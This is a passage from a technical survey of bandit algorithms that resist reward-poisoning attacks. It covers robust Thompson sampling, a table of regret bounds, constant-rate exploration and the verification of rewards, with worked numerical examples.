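Thompson sampling needs a different repair, because it can't compute the correct posterior from altered rewards. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, replace the posterior with a "pseudo-posterior" that assumes the attacker has spent his whole budget on lowering this arm. After n pulls, the learner draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/(n + 1) and mean

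(sum of the observed rewards + C̄) / (n + 1),

where C̄ is the budget it guards against. Suppose C̄ = 25, and the attacker has reported 0 for all nine pulls of an arm with a mean of 0.9. The usual posterior would be centred on 0, but the pseudo-posterior is centred on 2.5, so the learner keeps pulling the arm. A budget of 25 pays for about 27 such lies. After 999 pulls, the added term is down to 0.025 and hardly affects the learner's choices.

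If C̄ is at least C, the expected regret in true means is of order √(KT log K) + KC̄. If C is unknown, the learner can set C̄ = √(T log K / K), which makes the two terms equal. Its regret is then of order √(KT log K) for any C up to C̄, with no useful guarantee for larger C. The proof has a constant of about e⁶⁴, or 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound is too large to be informative for any run that could take place. Xu, Wang and Singh acknowledge that the constant is large and argue from experiments that the real one is small.

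The simulations used five arms over 5,000 rounds, with ten repeats of each experiment. They tested two attacks from Jun and colleagues (the one designed for UCB or ε-greedy learners and the oracle attack) with a budget of 25. The regret of UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling rose rapidly throughout, while that of the robust version levelled off after the first rounds. When the robust learner knew C, its regret grew almost in proportion to the budget. When it didn't, its regret jumped once the budget passed a threshold, as expected with a C̄ of about 40 in this setting.

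For linear contextual bandits, Xu, Wang and Singh instead give less weight to rewards from contexts that would otherwise influence the estimate too much. With five arms, five features and a budget of C = 200, the learner chose the best arm almost every time after the first rounds, even when it didn't know C. The theory for unknown C covers only budgets up to about √5,000 ≈ 71, so the method did better here than its guarantee. It performed about as well as the best existing robust algorithm for the problem.

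The 2025 paper *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, alongside an attacker that learns to poison its rewards. The trained model did better in bandit tests than the robust algorithms it was compared with, but these experiments don't guarantee its performance against every attacker.

The table lists the bounds for independent arms and for the linear bandits studied by Bogunovic and colleagues. It leaves out constants and, except in the first three rows, some logarithmic factors. S is again the sum of log T / Δᵢ over inferior arms.

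| Learner | Attacker | Knows C? | Order of the regret | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, layers | Commits first | No | Sum over inferior arms of (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ) / Δᵢ | Altered rewards; also holds for true |
| BARBAR | Commits first | No | KC + S × log(K log T / δ) | True means |
| Zimmert and Seldin | Commits first | No | S + √(C × S) | Altered rewards; add up to 2C for true |
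| Wang and colleagues, wide intervals | Sees the arm | Yes | S + KC | True rewards |
| Wang and colleagues, phases | Sees the arm | No | √(KT) + KC² | True rewards |
| Wang and colleagues, many copies | Sees the arm | No | √(KC) × T^(2/3) | True rewards |
| Xu, Wang and Singh | Sees the arm | Yes | √(KT log K) + KC | True means |
| Xu, Wang and Singh | Sees the arm | No | √(KT log K) if C is at most √(T log K / K) | True means |
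| Bogunovic and colleagues | Sees the arm and its noise | Yes | √T plus a term in C | True rewards |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Sees the arm and its noise | No | √T plus a term in C² | True rewards |

### Smoothed responses and verified rewards

A learner can also give up on sublinear regret and aim for a fixed share of the best arm's reward. Zuo's 2024 paper does this with "smoothed responses", where the learner doesn't switch entirely to whichever arm looks best. It proves that two simple algorithms achieve a competitive ratio (the learner's reward divided by the best arm's) as close to 1 as desired.

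A learner can limit the damage by exploring at random at a constant rate. Suppose it picks A or B at random in 5% of rounds and otherwise pulls the arm with the higher average. Over a million rounds without an attack, it pulls B about 25,000 times and loses 10,000 in reward. To keep A's average below B's for the whole run, an attacker has to offset about 25,000 random pulls of A at 0.4 each, which also comes to 10,000. With a budget of 1,000, the attacker can do this for only about 100,000 rounds, and the learner still earns about 95% of what it would have earned by always pulling A. UCB would earn only about 56% after an attack that used a few units of budget. However, constant exploration makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to T even if nobody attacks.

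Rangi and colleagues avoid this trade-off by letting the learner verify a reward, at a cost, and see its true value, which the attacker can't change. In the earlier example, arm elimination discarded B after 691 honest pulls of each arm. If it verified those 1,382 rewards, it would discard B however much the attacker corrupted the rewards, and later corruption would make no difference because only A would be left. Rangi and colleagues prove that order log T verifications are enough to restore logarithmic regret against any amount of corruption, even if the attacker sees the arm. They prove this for a learner that explores first and then commits to an arm, and for a version of UCB. They also prove that no learner can recover logarithmic regret with fewer than order log T verifications.

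A learner limited to B verifications can combine them with BARBAR to get regret of order min(C, T/√B), ignoring logarithms, against attackers who commit first, where C is the attacker's budget and T is the number of rounds. With B true rewards, the learner can tell arms apart if their means differ by more than about 1/√B, and settling on an arm that close to the best loses at most about T/√B. With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, this loss is about 10,000, so verification improves the bound only if the attacker's budget is larger than 10,000.
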